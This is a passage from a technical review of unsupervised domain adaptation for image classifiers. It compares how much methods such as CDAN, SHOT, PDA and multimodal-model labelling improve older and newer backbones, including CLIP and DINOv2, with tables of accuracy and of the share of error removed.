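Kim and colleagues trained Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL with five adaptation methods. CDAN, the conditional version of DANN, performed best on average. With ConvNeXt-XL, it raised average accuracy on Office-Home from 83.5% to 89.5%, cutting the error by 36%.

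| Shift from photographs, ConvNeXt-XL | Source-only | CDAN | Points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, art | 85.1 | 90.2 | 5.1 | 34% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 74.0 | 84.6 | 10.6 | 41% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 91.4 | 93.8 | 2.4 | 28% |
| CUB, paintings | 71.9 | 83.7 | 11.8 | 42% |
| DomainNet, mean of five styles | 45.3 | 51.2 | 5.9 | 11% |

The clip-art row contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that every adaptation method reduced accuracy on the shift from photographs to clip art in Office-Home. The table behind the claim lists source-only ConvNeXt-XL at 74.0% on art and 85.1% on clip art. Three other tables in the paper give these two figures the other way round, and the table behind the claim also reverses the figures for Swin-L. Its adapted results can't be reversed too, because clip art would then be easier than art, which it isn't for any source-only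 backbone trained on photographs.

With the columns in the right order, the negative transfer disappears. All five methods improved both backbones on clip art, art and product pictures, with gains of 3.3 to 10.6 points on clip art. The mistake does not affect the averages.

Negative transfer did occur on DomainNet's quick drawings, which are rough outlines. Source-only ConvNeXt-XL recognised only 11.4% of them. Of the ten combinations of method and backbone, seven did worse than source-only training, one made no difference and two helped. With minimum class confusion (MCC), accuracy fell to 1.9%. MCC learns from its own predictions on the target, and it may have failed so badly because nearly nine in ten of them were wrong at the start. CDAN gained 2.5 points with ConvNeXt-XL and lost 0.4 with Swin-L. On camera traps, whose images differ by place instead of style, no method added more than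 about a point.

### Comparing the gain with that of ResNet-50

The choice of baseline determines whether 36% is more or less than adaptation achieves with a weak backbone. Kim and colleagues copied published ResNet-50 scores for the adaptation methods instead of rerunning them. CDAN's published Office-Home average with photographs as the source is 69.7%. Compared with Kim and colleagues' own source-only figure of 64.1%, CDAN removes only 16% of the error, so adaptation would appear to work more than twice as well with ConvNeXt-XL.

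This calculation mixes two training recipes. Long and colleagues' source-only average on the same three shifts was 51.7%, and against that baseline CDAN removes 37%. (Kim and colleagues print an average of 46.1% beside these three figures, but that isn't the average of the three.) More recently, *Revisiting Diffusion Fine-Tuning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists source-only training and CDAN side by side for an older convolutional backbone.

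| Office-Home from photographs | Source-only | CDAN | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, baseline and CDAN from different recipes | 64.1 | 69.7 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, both from Long and colleagues | 51.7 | 69.7 | 37% |
| Older convolutional backbone, both from Qi and colleagues | 61.3 | 73.2 | 31% |
| ConvNeXt-XL, both from Kim and colleagues | 83.5 | 89.5 | 36% |

The 31% figure is probably the most useful reference, because its source-only baseline is close to what Kim and colleagues obtained with careful tuning. Compared with that figure, CDAN removed about as large a share of the error with ConvNeXt-XL as with a much weaker backbone, but the gain halved from 12 percentage points to 6.

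### Small backbones with equal pretraining

In 2024, Kalluri and colleagues ran source-only training and adaptation in the same code, UDA-Bench, to avoid mixing training recipes. They compared ResNet-50 with four newer backbones: Swin-V2-T, ConvNeXt-T, DeiT3-S and ResMLP-S, which uses neither convolutions nor the attention found in transformers. All five have 22 to 30 million weights and the same pretraining on ImageNet-1K. The experiment therefore tests the effect of architecture, without the larger networks and pretraining datasets that gave Kim and colleagues most of their improvement.

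On the DomainNet shift from photographs to clip art, source-only Swin reached 55.5%, slightly above the 54.5% of the best published adaptation method with ResNet-50. Adaptation still helped most of the newer backbones, but less than it helped ResNet-50. The best method's relative improvement over the source-only baseline was 20% with ResNet-50, 10% with DeiT and 7% with Swin. The last two columns below are approximate because they are converted from these rounded percentages.

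| Shift | Backbone | Source-only | Gain as percentage of baseline | Points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art | ResNet-50 | 44.9 | 20% | 9.0 | 16% |
| | DeiT3-S | 50.8 | 10% | 5.1 | 10% |
| | Swin-V2-T | 55.5 | 7% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Office-Home, art to product pictures | ResNet-50 | 53.3 | 18% | 9.6 | 21% |
| | Swin-V2-T | 72.6 | 8% | 5.8 | 21% |

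On DomainNet, switching from ResNet-50 to Swin adds 10.7 points, and adapting ResNet-50 adds 9.0. Doing both adds about 14.5 points, rather than the almost 20 expected if the two fixed different mistakes. Adaptation therefore adds about 3.8 points to Swin, less than half of what it adds to ResNet-50.

The best method recovered 24% of the accuracy lost between photographs and clip art with ResNet-50 and 13% with Swin, a drop of almost half. This measure excludes the error rate on new photographs, which was 18% for ResNet-50 and 14% for Swin, so pictures that no classifier could get right don't fully explain the fall in the share of error removed.

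On Office-Home, the gain in points also fell, but the share of error that adaptation removed didn't. Kalluri and colleagues tested on a tenth of the images, roughly 400 per style, so this result is less precise, and a two-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

On the shift from bird photographs to drawings, one adaptation method kept much of its gain with a stronger backbone, while another lost most of it. Kalluri and colleagues report results for these two further methods in a supplement. BSP, which stops a few directions from dominating the features, gained 20% over the baseline with ResNet-50 and 12% with DeiT. ILADA, which uses similarities between individual images, gained 15% and 3%. I calculate from the source-only figures that BSP removed about 22% of the error with ResNet-50 and 15% with DeiT, while ILADA removed about 17% and 4%.

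### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is between test sets. On Office-Home, adaptation removed roughly the same share of error for weak and strong backbones in both studies, but on DomainNet the share fell as backbones got stronger. Kim and colleagues also tested the DomainNet shift from photographs to clip art, where CDAN raised ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy from 67.7% to 72.1%, removing 14% of the error. With the same backbone, CDAN removed 41% of the error on the Office-Home shift of the same name.

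This may be because Office-Home is much smaller than DomainNet. With few labelled images, a classifier can gain from unlabelled ones simply because it trains on more pictures of chairs and tables. The shift from art to product pictures supports this. In UDA-Bench, ResNet-50 was 6.8 points less accurate on product pictures than on new art pictures, yet adaptation gained 9.6 points, so it must have done more than undo the effect of the change in style.

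Scale may matter too. Contrary to expectation, adaptation may remove a larger share when the backbone is much larger. For clip art in DomainNet, the share is 16% with ResNet-50, 9% with the small Swin and 14% with the much larger ConvNeXt-XL. For birds, the share fell from ResNet-50 to the small DeiT, but CDAN removed 42% with ConvNeXt-XL. These figures come from different code and, for birds, different methods, so they don't establish a trend, but they are evidence against the idea that the share must keep falling as source-only accuracy rises.

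The pretrained features may be one reason. Kim and colleagues plotted the features of photographs and clip art before any fine-tuning. The two styles were separate with ResNet-50, but with ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L they overlapped and the classes formed clearer clusters. The overlap leaves less for alignment to do, but clearer clusters make the first predictions on target images more reliable, so methods that use those predictions could correct more of the remaining mistakes. These plots reduce many dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive.

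The training settings also differed. Kalluri and colleagues trained all backbones with the same optimiser and initial learning rate, and acknowledge that transformers might do better with another optimiser. They also kept the settings recommended by each method's inventors, mostly for ResNet-50. Both choices could reduce the gains from adaptation with newer backbones. Kim and colleagues found little sign that the best settings depend on network size. When they varied one setting each in CDAN and MCC, the best value was the same for small and large networks, but they tested this on only one shift.

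Both sets of scores differ somewhat from what an engineer would see in use. Kim and colleagues tested the methods on the same target images they had adapted to. Kalluri and colleagues used separate test images but stopped training at the checkpoint that scored best on them, which requires target labels.

### Evidence from more than 500 backbones

*Key Design Choices in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Maracani, Camoriano and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison. In source-free adaptation, the source images are no longer available when adaptation begins, for example because they are private. The algorithm has only the unlabelled target images and a model trained on the source images.

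Simple Class Alignment (SCA), one of the five methods tested, leaves the backbone unchanged. It averages the source features of each class to get one reference point per class. It then assigns each target image to the nearest point, moves each point to the centre of its assigned images, and repeats these two steps. SHOT, another of the five, keeps the classification layer fixed and trains the backbone to reproduce pseudo-labels obtained by a similar clustering. An extra loss favours predictions that are confident for each image but varied across the target images.

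Maracani and colleagues ran SCA on more than 500 backbones and the more compute-intensive methods on 59, across 74 source-target pairs. A backbone's ImageNet accuracy explained 81% of the variation in target accuracy without adaptation and 73% after SCA. Also accounting for whether pretraining used the larger ImageNet collection raised these figures to 94% and 90%. The same backbones therefore tend to be best with and without adaptation. The gain from SCA was often smaller for the best backbones, and they raise diminishing returns as an open question. However, they measured the gain in percentage points, and a high baseline leaves fewer points to gain.

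Their results for SHOT let us compare the two backbones by the share of error that adaptation removes. The ResNet-50 below was pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and the ViT-B on the larger collection. Modern Office-31 contains images of office objects in four settings, one of them synthetic.

| Test set | ResNet-50, source-only → SHOT | Share | ViT-B, source-only → SHOT | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Office-31 | 56.4 → 80.6 | 56% | 86.9 → 93.9 | 53% |
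| VisDA-2017 | 49.6 → 71.6 | 44% | 77.9 → 87.5 | 43% |
| Office-Home | 55.5 → 68.9 | 30% | 79.9 → 84.4 | 22% |

Adaptation added less than half as many percentage points with ViT-B as with ResNet-50 on all three datasets. The share of error it removed hardly changed on two of them and fell on Office-Home. Even on Office-Home, results from the usual training procedure may understate what adaptation can do. When Maracani and colleagues trained only the new layers on the source data and left the backbone unchanged until SHOT began, ViT-B reached 86.5%, with 33% less error than ordinary source-only training.

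SHOT helped the larger ViT-L less than it helped ResNet-50. Averaged over four collections, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 65.5% to 77.3%, removing 34% of the error, and ViT-L's from 86.0% to 88.4%, removing 17%. Unstable training explains part of the difference. On one collection, Adaptiope, five runs of SHOT with ViT-L averaged 84.6% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Splitting the same batch over four processors raised the average to 88.3% and reduced the deviation to 1.4 points. Using the more stable result would raise the overall share of error removed with ViT-L to about 22%, still well below the share for ResNet-50.

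### How normalisation affects the baseline

Some of adaptation's large gains with ResNet-50 come from repairing damage done by source-only training. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread over many training images. If the network is fine-tuned on photographs, the stored averages describe photographs and may be wrong for clip art. Most newer backbones use layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features using only that image's values, so they need no stored averages.

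Maracani and colleagues compared 32 backbones of the older type with 27 of the newer type. The table shows the average change in target accuracy, in points, relative to a baseline that freezes the backbone and trains only a classifier on the source data.

| | Batch normalisation | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the source | −2.2 | +3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the source, then SHOT | +9.7 | +9.6 |
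| Difference made by SHOT | 11.9 | 6.0 |

SHOT appears to help the older type twice as much as the newer one when compared with source-only fine-tuning. But the whole procedure, source fine-tuning followed by SHOT, helps both types equally when compared with frozen features. The difference comes entirely from the effect of source fine-tuning before adaptation begins. The two types also differ in age and architecture, so normalisation may not be the only cause.

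Fine-tuning on the source data gave worse results than freezing the backbone in 52% of cases with batch normalisation and 28% with layer normalisation. After SHOT, these rates fell to 6% and 3%. Replacing batch normalisation's stored averages with averages from the target images takes less computation than SHOT, but in tests by Maracani and colleagues it sometimes recovered only part of the lost performance and sometimes reduced performance further.

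This may also explain part of the decline in UDA-Bench, which compared ResNet-50 with backbones such as Swin and DeiT. The decline would still be real for someone who fine-tunes in the ordinary way. But this explanation suggests that adaptation has less to repair in newer backbones, not that it is less able to use the target images.

### The best method changes with the backbone

An average over methods would hide large differences between them. The next table compares the figures that Qi and colleagues list for an older convolutional backbone with those that Kim and colleagues obtained with ConvNeXt-XL. Photographs are the source domain in every case. The AFN method increases the length of the feature vectors. Brackets show the share of error removed.

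| | Office-Home, older backbone | Office-Home, ConvNeXt-XL | DomainNet, ConvNeXt-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 61.3 | 83.5 | 45.3 |
| DANN | 70.7 (24%) | 86.7 (19%) | 48.8 |
| CDAN | 73.2 (31%) | 89.5 (36%) | 51.2 |
| AFN | 70.6 (24%) | 85.5 (12%) | 46.7 |
| MDD | 73.1 (31%) | 86.4 (18%) | 42.8 |
| MCC | 73.6 (32%) | 88.9 (33%) | 45.6 |

CDAN and MCC kept their shares on Office-Home, while the shares of AFN and margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) fell by almost half or more. On DomainNet, MDD was 2.5 points worse than no adaptation. CDAN is the oldest of these four methods, yet it did best with ConvNeXt-XL on both test sets. MDD had been 2 points ahead of CDAN in the published ResNet-50 scores that Kim and colleagues collected.

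Kalluri and colleagues saw the same thing with small backbones. On DomainNet's photograph-to-clip-art task, CDAN was best with Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT, but MCC was best with ResMLP. When all methods used DeiT, PMTrans, a newer method designed for transformers, did worse than CDAN on DomainNet and worse than another adversarial method, DALN, on birds. PMTrans had looked better in earlier comparisons partly because its competitors used ResNet-50. In their supplementary tests, AFN and another method, MCD, did worse than source-only training in most cases, and the gap was larger with newer backbones.

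The ranking of source-free methods also changed with the backbone. With ResNet-50, SCA was the weakest of the five methods that Maracani and colleagues tested, averaging 71.7% against 78.8% for the best. With ViT-L, it tied with SHOT for first at 88.4%, although it only moves the class reference points. NRC and AAD, two more elaborate methods that rely on neighbouring images in feature space, reached 84.3% and 80.2% with ViT-L, below the 86.0% of source-only training.

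The most likely explanation is that researchers developed these methods on ResNet-50 and a few test sets, and kept the designs and settings that scored well there. Published rankings also partly reflect chance. Maracani and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds and found that the differences between methods were often smaller than the variation between runs of the same method, yet most papers report a single run. One method's success or failure on a strong backbone is therefore weak evidence about adaptation in general.

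### Results since 2025

Recent papers use transformers more often, but their baselines still vary. For source-only ViT-B on Office-31, a small set of images of office objects from a shop's website and two cameras, *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports an average of 84.6%, Maracani and colleagues found 89.7%, and the figures in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* average 91.9%. *VirDA* (2025), which adapts the input to a reused backbone and trains few additional weights, reports improvements of 2% to 10% over fine-tuning the same backbone on Office-31. The three baselines differ by up to 7.3 points, almost as much as the largest of those improvements.

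Averaged over six shifts in each test set, the joint contrastive-adversarial method lowered the accuracy of ViT-B from 91.9% to 88.6% on Office-31, from 80.6% to 74.7% on Office-Home and from 44.2% to 37.1% on DomainNet. One possible reason is that the backbone first trains on source and target images without class labels, then stays frozen while a classifier learns from the source labels, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lets the labels shape the backbone as well. The first stage also makes 800 passes through fairly small datasets, which may overwrite useful pretrained features. The result is a reason for caution about this way of adapting a pretrained backbone, but it is weak evidence about methods such as CDAN that use the source labels throughout.

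In one case from the same experiments, a stronger backbone did not replace adaptation. On the six DomainNet shifts, CDAN raised a ResNet from 32.1% to 44.1%, level with source-only ViT-B. On the shift from photographs to clip art, the adapted ResNet was ahead, with 51.4% against 47.4%. The ViT-B baseline may be weak, since Kim and colleagues reached 58.6% with a ViT-B on that shift. On Office-Home, source-only ViT-B was clearly ahead, averaging 80.6%, while CDAN lowered the ResNet from 53.8% to 52.0%. On the same six shifts, Qi and colleagues list a gain of more than 8 points for CDAN, so even whether an established method helps can depend on the training recipe.

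Qi and colleagues themselves took a different route in 2026. They fine-tuned an image generator, SDXL, on labelled source and unlabelled target images and used it to make labelled pictures in the target style. Adding these pictures to existing adaptation methods raised accuracy further:

| | MCC, convolutional backbone | Share of remaining error removed | SSRT, transformer backbone | Share of remaining error removed |
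|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 89.6 → 91.8 | 21% | 93.5 → 95.5 | 31% |
| Office-Home | 72.2 → 76.5 | 15% | 85.4 → 88.2 | 19% |
| Smaller version of DomainNet | 61.4 → 64.0 | 7% | 80.8 → 84.4 | 19% |

On all three datasets, the generated images removed a larger share of the remaining error with the transformer than with the weaker backbone, so further adaptation still helped the stronger model. These gains are measured against an already adapted model, and the two columns differ in method as well as backbone. SDXL, which generated the images, was itself pretrained on a large image collection, so some of the gain may come from that collection rather than from the unlabelled target images. Fine-tuning SDXL for all the Office-Home shifts took about 81 hours on one A100 GPU.

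## Does adaptation still help web-scale models such as CLIP and DINO?

Adaptation can still improve CLIP, but on common test sets it often adds only one or two points to the best result without it. With DINOv2, older adaptation methods raised accuracy by about a point at most when source and target had the same classes, and some lowered it.

Web-scale models are hard to improve on through adaptation because they already offer two strong alternatives to it. Image-text models such as CLIP offer zero-shot classification, which requires no training on source labels or target images. Web-scale models also have features good enough to use unchanged, so an engineer can freeze the backbone and train only a simple classifier on source labels. A linear classifier trained this way is called a linear probe.

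With CLIP, both competitors are linear classifiers on the same features. Let $z$ be the features of an image and $w_i$ the features of a phrase such as "a photo of a chair" for class $i$. Zero-shot CLIP gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\cos(w_i,z)/t}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(w_j,z)/t}},$$

where the temperature $t$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the closest phrase. A linear probe replaces the phrase features with weights learned from source images. It can pick up distinctions that the class names miss, but it gives up what CLIP learned from captions and depends on the style of the source.

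Whether zero-shot classification or a linear probe is more accurate depends on the test set. *Prompt-based Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared them on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The linear probe was more accurate on Office-31, with 84.3% against 77.5%, but zero-shot classification was more accurate on Office-Home, with 82.1% against 72.4%. A study that compares adaptation only with source-only training can therefore credit adaptation with accuracy that CLIP already had.

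### How fine-tuning can damage good features

On new source images, fine-tuning usually does better than training a linear probe on a frozen backbone, because it lets the features adjust to the task. It can do worse on target images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on ten shifts, six with ResNet-50 and four with CLIP ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on new source images, compared with 82.9% for linear probes. On target images, it averaged 59.3%, compared with 66.2% for the probes. The last column below shows the results of training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning.

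| Target accuracy | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches to three other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to a near-replica of it | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Mean of ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

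Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a two-layer linear network that predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ is the backbone and $v$ is the new classification layer. For a source image $x$ with correct output $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is $2(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top$. When $v$ is random, the error $v^\top Bx-y$ is usually large, so the backbone changes a lot before $v$ has become useful. Because of the factor $x^\top$, the backbone changes only along directions that occur in the source images. A target image orthogonal to all source images therefore keeps its old features, while $v$ adjusts to the new source features.

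For example, suppose each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained backbone computes the single feature $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, which already equals the correct output. In the source domain, $x_2$ is always 0. A linear probe trained there learns the weight $v=1$, which gives the correct output for any values of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

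Fine-tuning instead changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$, which is enough to make the output correct for every source image. If $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are tiny, $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at 1, and training ends with $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. But $b_2$ is still 1, so a target image with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ gets 0.79 instead of 1. If $v$ starts at 2, the same image gets 1.82. Fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged only if $v$ starts at 1.

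For networks of this kind, Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning from a randomly initialized layer leaves some target error throughout training, even with perfect pretrained features, which would give a linear probe no target error. Stopping early therefore can't eliminate the error. In the experiments, choosing the stopping point and learning rate by target accuracy raised fine-tuning's accuracy only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probes.

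Real networks match the theory less closely. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The target features changed less, as predicted, but only by about a tenth, so the measurement only weakly supports the proposed mechanism, although the drop in accuracy is clear.

Fine-tuning is more likely to do damage when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker backbone on Living-17, fine-tuning beat the probe on the target by 71% to 66%, presumably because the features needed improvement. The damage seems to conflict with Maracani and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning usually helped backbones with layer normalisation. Batch normalisation may explain part of the damage to Kumar and colleagues' ResNet-50s, but not all of it, because fine-tuning also damaged CLIP ViT-B/16, which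 uses layer normalisation. After fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs, CLIP reached 52.4% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, while the probe reached 70.6%.

### Two remedies that need no target images

The example suggests that the simplest remedy is to start fine-tuning from a good classification layer. An engineer first trains a linear probe on the frozen backbone, then fine-tunes the whole network from there. Because the errors are already small, the backbone changes little. On Living-17, the features changed less than a tenth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

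On DomainNet, this change raised target accuracy from 55.5% to 80.7%, which cut the error by 57% without using any target images. Few adaptation methods achieve as much. An adaptation method that happened to preserve the features could greatly outperform ordinary fine-tuning even if its unlabelled images did not help.

The other remedy averages the weights of the fine-tuned network with those of the pretrained one:

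$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

With CLIP, the phrase features serve as the pretrained classification layer, so the two networks have matching weights and can be combined into a single network that takes no more compute to run. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) describes this method, WiSE-FT, as a good compromise between source and target accuracy. The paper applies a similar idea to frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features by averaging the outputs of several small added networks. That version learns from a few labelled images per class, so it is another way to strengthen a baseline, not a form of unsupervised adaptation.

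### Older adaptation methods on frozen backbones

*Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (Deng and Jia, 2023) tests whether existing adaptation methods still help when the backbone is a frozen web-scale model. In universal domain adaptation, the source and target may each contain classes the other lacks. The classifier must label images of the shared classes and reject images of unknown ones. A common measure is the H-score, $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy on known classes and $b$ is the share of unknown images the classifier rejects.

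The table shows H-scores averaged over Office-31, Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet, in the setting where the source and target each have private classes. DANCE groups similar target images, OVANet trains a yes-or-no classifier for each class, and UniOT matches target images to class reference points and learns from the confident matches. For DINOv2 and CLIP, source-only training updates only the classification layer.

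| | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 ViT-L | CLIP ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 47.6 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| DANCE | 37.3 | 74.7 | 79.0 |
| OVANet | 62.3 | 69.3 | 77.2 |
| UniOT | 66.4 | 75.8 | 83.1 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with CLIP or DINOv2 raised the source-only score by 27 to 29 points, more than any adaptation method gained on ResNet-50. Deng and Jia conclude that existing methods generally fail to beat the source-only baseline. This fits the DINOv2 results, but with CLIP, UniOT still beat the baseline by 6 points. Part of that gain depends on where each method sets its threshold for rejecting an image. On a second measure, which covers all possible thresholds, UniOT beat source-only training by 8 points with ResNet-50 and 2 with CLIP, but trailed it by 4 with DINOv2.

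As in UDA-Bench, the methods ran with the settings their inventors chose for older backbones, so better tuning might help them. The learning rate seems to have mattered when Deng and Jia fine-tuned whole backbones. On VisDA, the source-only H-score of a CLIP ViT-B was 70.3 with the backbone frozen but 2.2 after fine-tuning. A network that started from random weights scored 8.0. Deng and Jia used the same learning rate for every pretrained backbone, whereas Kumar and colleagues tried several and saw no comparable drop. The rate was therefore probably too high for CLIP, and feature distortion was probably not the only cause.

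Their results for identical class lists are more useful for ordinary adaptation, because they include zero-shot, source-only and adapted accuracy on the same CLIP ViT-L:

| | Zero-shot | Source-only | Averaged weights (WiSE-FT) | UniOT | CLIP distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 87.7 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 87.9 |
| Office-Home | 89.1 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 89.7 |
| VisDA-2017 | 87.6 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
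| DomainNet, three styles | 79.5 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 80.3 |

UniOT beat source-only training on all four test sets, by 8 points on VisDA. But zero-shot classification beat UniOT on three of them. Averaging weights also did better than UniOT on three, without using target images.

The last column is Deng and Jia's own method. It trains a new classification layer to reproduce CLIP's zero-shot probabilities on the unlabelled target images. It uses the source labels only to choose the temperature of those probabilities, treating half of the source classes as known and half as unknown. Temperature scaling makes little difference to plain accuracy, but without it the classifier's confidence was so low that it rejected almost every image as unknown. This distillation gained less than a point over zero-shot classification on each test set. On Office-31, where source labels are useful, it scored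 3.5 points below source-only training.

Newer backbones strengthen the frozen-feature baseline. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear probes on 12 small classification datasets averaged 93.0% accuracy with the largest DINOv3 model and 93.7% with SigLIP, an image-text model. On CUB's bird photographs, DINOv3 led SigLIP, 92.4% to 90.3%. These probes train and test on the same kind of image, so they measure feature quality, not how much adaptation would add under a domain shift.

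### Adapting CLIP through its prompts

Later methods use CLIP's text side instead of treating CLIP as an ordinary image backbone. Bai and colleagues' prompt-based distribution alignment (PDA) freezes CLIP's weights and learns its prompts, which are short series of vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a". The ViT version also adds learned vectors to the image encoder, so training can slightly change both the phrase features and the image features.

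Training works as follows:

1. Zero-shot CLIP labels the target images, and PDA discards labels whose probability falls below a threshold.
2. For each class, PDA averages the features of the most confident source images and, separately, of the most confident target images. This gives two reference points per class.
3. A base branch learns prompts that classify the source images by their true labels and the target images by the labels from step 1.
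4. An alignment branch compares each image with the reference points and mixes the most similar ones into its features. A photographed chair thus takes on some of the features of clip-art chairs, and the other way round. This branch learns from the same labels as the base branch.
5. At test time, PDA combines the predictions of both branches.

Bai and colleagues report all three necessary results on one backbone, CLIP ViT-B/16. Source-only training here means learning prompts from source labels alone.

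| | Zero-shot | Source-only | PDA | Gain over the better baseline | Share of its error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 82.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 1.5 | 9% |
| Office-31 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 1.6 | 15% |
| VisDA-2017 | 88.9 | 83.5 | 89.7 | 0.8 | 7% |

The choice of baseline matters most on VisDA. PDA scored 6.2 points higher than source-only training and cut the error by 38%, but most of that gain reversed harm done by the source training. Training on computer renderings had made CLIP worse at recognising real images. Adding the zero-shot labels to the base branch alone restored 3.8 points.

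On Office-31, by contrast, source labels raised accuracy by 12 points, with the largest gains in transfer between its two cameras, whose pictures are very similar. Adaptation added further gains mainly in transfer from shop pictures to camera pictures, where PDA scored about 4 points higher than MaPLe, a comparable method that learns prompts from source labels only.

A smaller version of CLIP gives a rough check on whether adaptation helps stronger models less. *Empowering Source-Free Domain Adaptation via MLLM-Guided Reliability-Based Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Patwari and colleagues, 2024) lists 72.4% accuracy on Office-Home for zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet backbone. PDA reached 75.3% with the ResNet-50 version, removing about 11% of the zero-shot error. It removed 20% with the stronger ViT-B/16, so the gain did not shrink as the model improved. However, PDA learned only text prompts for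 the ResNet, and neither study gives a source-only result for that model.

PADCLIP tunes CLIP's own weights instead of freezing them, and adjusts the learning rate to limit forgetting. It reached 76.6% on Office-Home with a ResNet. This is only slightly better than PDA, but it shows that training all of CLIP doesn't have to cause the collapse that Deng and Jia saw.

Other methods differ mainly in how they combine text and images. In *Unified Modality Separation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing images with phrases wastes information, because CLIP's image and text features remain distinct even after joint training. In their example, an image-based classifier is better at recognising a chair, and a text-based one at recognising a file cabinet. They split CLIP's image features into a part for each classifier and combine the two predictions. *Multi-Prompt Progressive Alignment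 for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) addresses another weakness of zero-shot labels, that they make no use of the source labels. It fine-tunes one copy of CLIP on each source, labels the target images by a vote among the copies, and then discards the copies because they tend to overfit their sources. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) also describes SWG, which selects target images with confident zero-shot labels and also learns from softened probabilities.

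Adaptation can produce good results without image-text pretraining. On Office-Home, PDA reached 85.7%, barely above the 85.4% that Bai and colleagues list for SSRT, an adaptation method for an image-only transformer. On Office-31, *VirDA* reached 92.8% with a frozen image-only backbone, compared with PDA's 91.2%. *VirDA* learns a pattern for each setting and overlays it on parts of the image before the backbone processes it. The backbones differ, and an image-only model has no zero-shot result, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of pretraining.

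### Multimodal models as labellers

A multimodal language model, which answers questions about images in words, can supply the missing target labels directly. Chen and colleagues' method, RCL, uses three such models, LLaVA-34B, InstructBLIP-XXL and ShareGPT4V-13B, to train a small classifier. Each model receives a target image and the list of class names, and must choose the closest name. If its answer isn't on the list, such as "Audi" when the class is "car", RCL converts the answer and the class names into vectors and picks the class with the most similar vector.

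Agreement among the three models determines when an image enters training. RCL is source-free, so the classifier starts from a network already trained on the source. On Office-Home, it proceeds in three stages:

1. The classifier learns from images on which all three models agree.
2. Images on which two models agree join the training set. If the classifier is at least 70% confident, its own prediction becomes the label. Otherwise the majority answer does.
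3. All remaining images join. If the classifier's confidence is below 95%, it may choose only among the classes that at least one of the models named. It also learns to give the same label to a lightly and a heavily altered copy of each image.

Average accuracy on Office-Home was 83.3% after the first stage, 89.3% after the second and 90.0% after the third. All three results can't be compared on the same backbone here, because a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet can't classify without further training. The zero-shot figures below are from LLaVA-34B, the best of the three labellers and a far larger model than the classifier, which is a ResNet-50, or a ResNet-101 for VisDA.

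| | Source-only ResNet | Zero-shot LLaVA-34B | ResNet after RCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 56.7 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| DomainNet, 126 classes | 52.7 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| VisDA-2017 | 45.3 | 92.1 | 93.2 |

On Office-Home, RCL gained 33 points over source-only training, but only 2.8 over prompting LLaVA directly. Part of the smaller gain comes from combining three models. When Chen and colleagues compared RCL with a majority vote of the strongest labellers, it led by 1.4 points. With weaker labellers it led by 4.3 points, so the training stages help more when the labels are worse. When three earlier adaptation methods supplied the labels, RCL reached 83.4%, just 0.1 points above the best of them.

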